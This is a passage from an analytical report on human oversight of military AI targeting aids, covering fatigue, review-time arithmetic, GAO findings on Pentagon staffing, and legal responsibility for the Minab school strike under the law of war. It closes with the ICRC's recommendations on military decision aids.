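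| NATO's principles (2021) | Left to members | Testing within defined uses, throughout the system's life | No minimum | Not mentioned |

Directive 3000.09, the tenets, the January strategy and NATO's principles do not mention fatigue. The two British texts and the Air Force note treat human limits as something that design should account for, but none of the three requires users to be rested before they use an aid.

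Armed forces regulate rest in documents separate from their AI texts. The US Navy requires that ships' crews have 7.5 hours available for sleep. US Air Force flying rules normally give aircrew 12 hours off duty before they report, including the chance of eight hours' uninterrupted sleep. A pilot who has been up all night should therefore not take off, but the AI texts do not prohibit an equally tired officer from approving the pilot's target.

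The directive requires realistic tests, which could include the last hour of a night watch, but a programme office can meet the requirement by testing a rested crew at noon. A useful comparison of rested and tired users would also need a fairly large sample. Suppose rested users accept 20 percent of an aid's wrong recommendations and tired users accept 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, testers would need about 82 people in each group, each facing one unexpected error, whereas the Berlin experiment had 16.

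The January strategy makes such a trial harder to fit in, because it sets a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Organising 164 people and a night without sleep would take much of that month, and the next model might be out before anyone had analysed the results. Users also learn where a model fails by working with it, and some of what they learn may not apply to its replacement. The Pentagon could reuse the same test and planted errors for every new model, which would at least show whether a replacement was worse.

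### What the National Academies found

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies study for the Air Force, examined the research behind the doctrine. The study committee expected AI to need human oversight for the foreseeable future, because it is brittle in unfamiliar situations, can have hidden biases and does not understand cause and effect. But the committee also recognised the return-to-manual problem, in which people supervising more reliable systems tend to be less ready to take over.

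The committee accepted the word "team" but did not treat the members as equals, since the person keeps authority and responsibility. It distinguished transparency, which lets the user see what the system is doing and is likely to do next, from explanation, which usually comes afterwards. Transparency is more useful to an air-defence crew with a minute to decide. If the display had shown how narrowly a track met the criteria for a missile, the Patriot crew would have had a reason to doubt that classification without having to read an explanation.

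Good teammates also know something about each other. The directive requires the operator to understand the weapon, but none of the texts in the table requires the software to have any information about the operator, such as how many alerts they have already handled or how long they have been awake. Adaptive automation would need that information. The committee left a system's awareness of its human teammates to further research, and listed 57 research objectives in all. Armed forces were therefore writing teaming into doctrine while researchers were still studying how to do it.

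### Three people to oversee responsible AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance and reports that the department had 378 uses of AI in February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division supporting responsible AI across the department had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The division advises programmes and does not inspect each one, but three people could not give many of them sustained help.

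Of 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council where different parts of the department discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of those parts told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during the gap. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. They also said they were unlikely to fill empty posts while the office was being reorganised. The shortage goes beyond one division, since GAO (2023) had already found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce.

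GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets, but that four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, an aid that nobody monitors could become less accurate as the enemy or the data changed, and its users might not notice for some time.

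The tenets have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they are in a memo, not a formal instruction. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. It had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after the report appeared. A better test will be whether it fills the seven posts.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to recognise when handing a decision to a machine is inappropriate. That requires training on the particular aid, and someone has to find its weak points before anyone can teach them. Three Democratic senators wrote to officials in September that the push for AI might be moving faster than the effort to govern it. The GAO figures support the senators' concern as far as staffing goes, but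 can't show whether a fully staffed division would have prevented any particular error.

### Speed and time to judge

Hegseth's case for moving fast is partly about buying and fielding software. In a January speech he said that for military AI the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) quotes him telling senators in the spring that the United States has to "stay ahead", including in targeting cycles. His case is also about combat, where a force that observes, decides and acts sooner can hit an enemy before the enemy moves or fires. For example, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited Maven in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee with cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours during the Iran war (Stanley, 2026).

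This argument is strongest when the threat determines how quickly people must act. A Patriot crew facing a real missile cannot take half an hour to decide, and a delay could get them killed. The argument is weaker for attacks on fixed sites, as at Minab, where the attacker chose the date. Stanley's figure also measures only how fast the process ran, not whether the targets were right.

The opposing view is that human approval is only a formality when the person has no time to judge. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* is the official record of a hearing in Congress on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance,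 Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and the ethicist Joe Chapa were among those who addressed human control, training and the time available for review. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch also testified. Nobody on the witness list represented the Pentagon or a company that sells to it, so the hearing did not test the military case for speed.

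Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, adds that AI can itself overload people by producing more data than they can process. This is an opinion article, but simple arithmetic supports the concern. If N reviewers receive R recommendations an hour and have no other duties, the time they can give each one is

t = 60 × N / R minutes

Three reviewers who receive 80 recommendations an hour have two and a quarter minutes for each. If better software doubles the number of recommendations, they have 68 seconds. Both cases would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval, because a human still approves every target. None of the texts sets a minimum review time, so it depends on how fast the software produces recommendations and how many reviewers are on duty.

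The two sides disagree less about planned strikes than they seem to. If Stanley's "weeks" means two weeks and his "hours" means six, Maven would save 330 hours, and a half-hour check of every target would use only half an hour of that, provided enough reviewers worked at the same time. The obstacle is finding enough reviewers, so a commander who says there is no time for review may actually be short of people. Checking 1,000 targets in one shift, for example, would take 42 reviewers.

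Doctrine could deal with this by setting a review time for each kind of decision and limiting how many recommendations one person may approve in an hour. Air defence would need a different rule, with most checks made beforehand through training, tests and limits on automatic fire. For a planned strike list, reviewing 80 recommendations an hour at five minutes each takes seven people. If they slowed down at night as much as the Berlin students did, it would take eight, and a commander with only seven would have to accept fewer recommendations until morning.

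## Who answers for an error

Suppose the commander with only seven reviewers still accepts all 80 recommendations an hour, and one of the recommended targets is a school. The law of war places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, even if they took a machine's advice. But a breach of those duties is not always a crime, and convicting one person does not settle who compensates the families or who has to fix the software.

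### The commander's duties

The main text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. Its proportionality rule also bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates.

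Article 57, on precautions, requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, so customary law governs a case like Minab. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and a duty to take feasible precautions as binding, but not all of the protocol's wording. Since July 2023, the Pentagon has instructed commanders in its law of war manual to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An old database entry that lists a school as a barracks is also available information, so it can weaken that presumption.

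The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that helps to develop this law. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC points out that the people who use a system, not the system, must comply with the law. It accepts that decision aids may reduce civilian harm, but calls someone who attacks based solely on a machine's output a "human rubber stamp".

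### What "feasible" means when software sets the pace

States generally define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. This definition can be read in two ways when software produces targets faster than people can check them.

Suppose three reviewers on a 12-hour shift receive 1,000 targets. They have 36 hours between them, or about two minutes and ten seconds for each target. If the number of staff counts as one of the circumstances, a two-minute check was all that was feasible, and the commander has done enough. But the commander could also have had the reviewers check 72 targets for half an hour each, struck those that day, and left the rest for later.

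The second reading is more convincing for planned strikes, because the duty to verify applies to each attack and waiting is usually practicable. Under the first reading, a commander could shrink the duty by dismissing reviewers or buying faster software. But military considerations also count, so the first reading may still hold for urgent targets, such as a launcher that could fire tonight.

In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similarly broad view. It called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute", and said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. On that view, the duty begins well before the final check of the screen and includes keeping the database current.

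### Four kinds of responsibility

| Whose responsibility | What an accuser must usually prove | An honest mistake based on a machine's advice | Known exhaustion or understaffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's, under criminal law | Intent or, in some courts, recklessness | Usually no war crime | Tends to excuse the operator |
| The commander's, for subordinates | That a subordinate committed a crime which the commander should have prevented or punished | None, if the subordinate committed no crime | Can support a case about the commander's own decisions |
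| The state's | That its forces broke an international rule | Disputed if the mistake was reasonable | Suggests that the state left out feasible checks |
| The supplier's | A broken contract or a defective product | Unlikely in US courts | Matters mainly if the supplier knew that users were relying on the product for a missing check |

Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it as a sufficient state of mind for guilt in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who had attacked civilians in Sarajevo, but ruled out negligence. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who believes the software and helps destroy a school has therefore probably committed no war crime, even if careless. National military law can go further. US law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty.

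In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military's investigation listed fatigue and a high tempo of operations among the contributing factors. The military gave 16 people administrative or disciplinary penalties but charged nobody with a crime. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

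The person who makes a mistake because of fatigue and the person who knew about the risk are often different people. A tired officer who misses a warning has not knowingly taken the risk it warned of, but the commander who wrote the roster may have known that the officer had been awake for 24 hours. On a destroyer with sleep-tracking rings, the fortnightly summary sent to the captain would be evidence of that knowledge, which gives captains a reason to prefer not to receive it.

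The usual legal doctrine of command responsibility is poorly suited to errors that begin with a machine, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. The more convincing the machine's error, the harder it is to show that an operator who relied on it in good faith committed a crime, and so to hold the commander responsible under the doctrine. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander for the commander's own decisions, such as ordering the attack or setting a pace that made it impossible to check the machine's output.

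A state can be responsible even if nobody has committed a crime. Article 91 of the protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable for compensation where that is due. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake breaks any rule, since the duty to verify is a duty to make an effort. States often pay without admitting liability.

Suppliers are the best protected. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded contractors that build equipment to the government's reasonably precise specifications and warn it of dangers they know about. Families of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because US law bars suits over combat activities in wartime. A software company's main legal risk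 is therefore a contract dispute, which only its customer can start.

### Does automation leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's actions only if they can predict and control them. A program that keeps learning after release changes its own rules, so neither its makers nor its operator can meet that condition. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for what they do.

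In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who should answer for civilian deaths caused by weapons that choose their own targets. He thought it unfair to blame programmers who had disclosed the weapon's limits, or a commander who could not control its choices. He also thought it pointless to punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to answer for such deaths, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

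ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) notes that decision aids are now concentrated "upstream of the use of force", in planning, targeting and the assessment of attacks. With these aids, a person approves every target, but that closes the responsibility gap only if that person could have found the mistake. An officer who has 45 seconds and the same wrong database entry as everyone else is formally in control but lacks the knowledge that Matthias thought responsibility requires.

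The main reply is that other people still have control and knowledge. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that commanders share responsibility for what autonomous weapons do because they decide how and where to use them. The same argument applies to decision aids, since a commander may not know which recommendations are wrong but still decides how many people check them and how quickly.

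The commander may also know that some recommendations are bound to be wrong. At the invented error rate from the earlier example, 14 in every 1,000 records describe places that are now civilian. Any one target is 98.6 percent likely to be correctly described, but if the errors are independent, the chance that a list of 1,000 has no errors is less than one in a million. A commander who has been told the error rate and approves the whole list unchecked knows that some strikes will hit civilian places, but doesn't know which strikes.

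This reply largely answers the moral question, because it identifies people who could have acted differently. It helps a prosecutor less, because a prosecutor has to prove what one person knew about one attack. Officials described Minab to the Los Angeles Times as an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one, and each of those decisions may have been lawful. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) addresses this difficulty for autonomous weapons by proposing that states pay for serious harm without anyone having to prove a crime. Extending the idea to decision aids would help victims' families and give armed forces a financial reason to find their own errors.

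### After the shootdowns and the collisions

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents involving automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447. She found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operators, who had only limited control over the system. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because they absorb blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation. Her evidence comes from a few well-known cases, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

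The inquiry into the Vincennes partly fits her description. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and blamed the disaster mainly on the crew's mistakes, although it also recommended changes to the displays. But the blame did not lead to punishment. Defense Secretary Carlucci rejected a proposed letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting liability, and Iran dropped its case at the International Court of Justice.

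The Patriot shootdowns fit less well, because neither the US nor the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss put most of the blame on the soldiers at the console. The public record shows no prosecution over either shootdown. The US Navy pilot's family could not have sued the government, because a 1950 Supreme Court ruling bars claims over deaths that arise from military service.

The two destroyer collisions are a better test of whether exhaustion shifts blame upwards, because investigators documented how little both crews had rested. The Navy charged both captains with negligent homicide but later dropped those charges. The McCain's captain and the Fitzgerald's officer of the deck pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also dismissed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, to which both ships belonged, but no admiral faced a court martial. Some of the blame therefore moved up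 to the people who controlled staffing and schedules, but only people who had been aboard received criminal convictions.

### After Minab

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Los Angeles Times reports that the mission found the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* quotes the mission's finding that US forces struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which describes recklessness.

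Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* describes two parts of the UN mission's reasoning. The school was hit more than once, which suggests that the missiles had not gone astray. The mission also cited statements by Trump and Hegseth that dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm. The repeated hits are good evidence that planners chose the building, but not that they knew it was a school. The statements show the leaders' attitudes, but they are little evidence of what the person who approved this target knew.

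If correct, CNN's report that commanders approved targets despite warnings about outdated records would be more direct evidence. Ynetnews reports, however, that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Other press accounts of the UN report do not mention this. If it is true, the old database entry is only part of the explanation, because planners also failed to check a claim about who was there.

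SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran* explains that when a fact-finding mission, which is not a court, finds "reasonable grounds", it means the evidence is a credible basis for the allegation and warrants further investigation. A prosecution looks unlikely because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, and the court might not accept recklessness as sufficient for a conviction.

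The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how differently lawyers can treat a strike based on a wrong record. The committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended no investigation. It thought the aircrew should not answer for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be blamed because another agency had misinformed them. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid compensation. The committee's finding is consistent with the UN mission's finding on Minab if the leaders in 1999 had no warning and the commanders in 2026 did. If the warnings never reached those commanders, the mission's finding is much harder to defend.

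The US government has not answered the mission's case. In *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, Shalev (2026) reports that investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and a senior administration official told the Los Angeles Times that "the United States does not target civilians". In June, Trump said that nobody had attacked the school intentionally. The attack could have been reckless even if both statements are true.

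Members of Congress have tried to hold more senior officials responsible. In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes an article of impeachment that connects the strike to Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection and his removal of the most senior military lawyers. It is unknown whether a civilian-harm review would have caught the mistake. An impeachment vote can settle political responsibility without answering that question, but a criminal court would have to answer it.

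Palantir's position that it does not answer for the underlying data may be a strong defence under its contract, and *Koohi* suggests that a suit by the victims' families would fail in a US court. The position is weaker on what the company could have known. Palantir employs former senior officers, some with high-level clearances, to keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters. They were well placed to notice that staff expected Maven to flag stale records, although no public evidence shows that they noticed. Palantir added a check after the strike, so one was possible, but US courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence.

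### Records that would let an investigator reconstruct the decision

Most of these disputes are about what someone saw and knew. In the Vincennes case, recorded radar data let investigators correct the crew's memory of the airliner's altitude. An investigator reviewing a target list would need a similar record for each approval.

| Record | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
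| Data version | The entry, image dates and warnings as they stood at the time | Whether anyone read them |
| Machine output | The recommendation, its rank and confidence score, and the software version | Whether the user relied on it |
| Time spent | How long each person had the target open | Whether they were interrupted |
| Checks made | Which sources they opened and what they changed | Whether they understood the sources |
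| Hours on duty | Length of shift, time available for sleep and targets already handled | How impaired that person was |

If a language model was involved, the record should also include the user's question and the documents that the model retrieved, because running the question again later may produce a different answer. Storing these records is practical. Even at 100 megabytes per target, records of all 13,000 targets from the first month of the Iran war would total 1.3 terabytes and fit on one ordinary disk.

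Such records would help most when investigators read them together. One approval after 45 seconds looks careless, but 960 of them in a 12-hour shift show that somebody set a pace at which nobody could have checked properly. Without the hours and the totals, investigators are likely to blame only the person who clicked, as Elish would predict.

The records can also mislead. Staff who know that the system counts opened sources may open them without reading them. The command under investigation should not be able to edit the log, so an inspector outside the command should hold a copy. Investigators also need prompt access, because people soon forget the details of a 45-second decision. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military delayed an intelligence review connected with Minab, although a separate investigation that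 began in March had interviewed service members.

Good records are of limited use if investigators are not looking for misconduct. The Associated Press's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* describes an Army inquiry into a March 2026 attack on a poorly protected port. An unnamed official said the inquiry aimed to establish the facts rather than find wrongdoing, and that it recommended no discipline. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, wants an outside body to investigate.

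Congress may at least obtain the Minab findings. The Straits Times reports that the House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completion, and that the Senate's draft would also try to force its release. But the 30 days start only when the investigation ends, and the Pentagon says it is continuing.

### What the ICRC recommends

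The ICRC's 2025 submission contains 16 preliminary recommendations on decision aids, and several would have applied directly to Minab. The ICRC recommends that users check an aid's output against every other reasonably available source and never make it the only basis for a legal judgement. Screens should show how current the underlying data are without overloading users with information. Developers should record the limits of their tests and make those limits available to users.

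It also recommends that states legally review aids that influence how forces use weapons, and consider automation bias in those reviews. These reviews would cover software such as Maven, which the US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover. It recommends that armed forces practise "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. After using an aid, they should review how people responded to its output, and suspend the aid if they find a serious problem.

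None of the 16 recommendations mentions fatigue or hours on duty. Under them, designers and reviewers should allow for human tendencies such as automation bias, but a force could follow them all and still have a sleep-deprived officer operate the system. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) comes closer to covering fatigue by proposing a moratorium until, among other conditions, the speed and scale of these systems are within users' cognitive capacities. Fatigue reduces those capacities, so a regulator applying this condition would need to set lower limits on speed and scale for tired users, such as those on night watch.

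*AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) sets out the position of the campaign group Article 36, which wants states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for recommending targets until rules exist. The ICRC does not go that far. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 (ICRC, 2026). According to Elbalad News, she said the organisation was not asking for an end to all military uses of AI, but that every attack needs human judgement even if a machine could apply the law accurately.

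Negotiations have concentrated on autonomous weapons. An ICRC working paper recommends banning those that target people and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature. On 20 November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that a review conference in Geneva had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. A treaty based on the paper's recommendations would not have covered most decision aids. UN members discussed military AI more broadly in June, including targeting and decision-making tools, but the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States did not attend.
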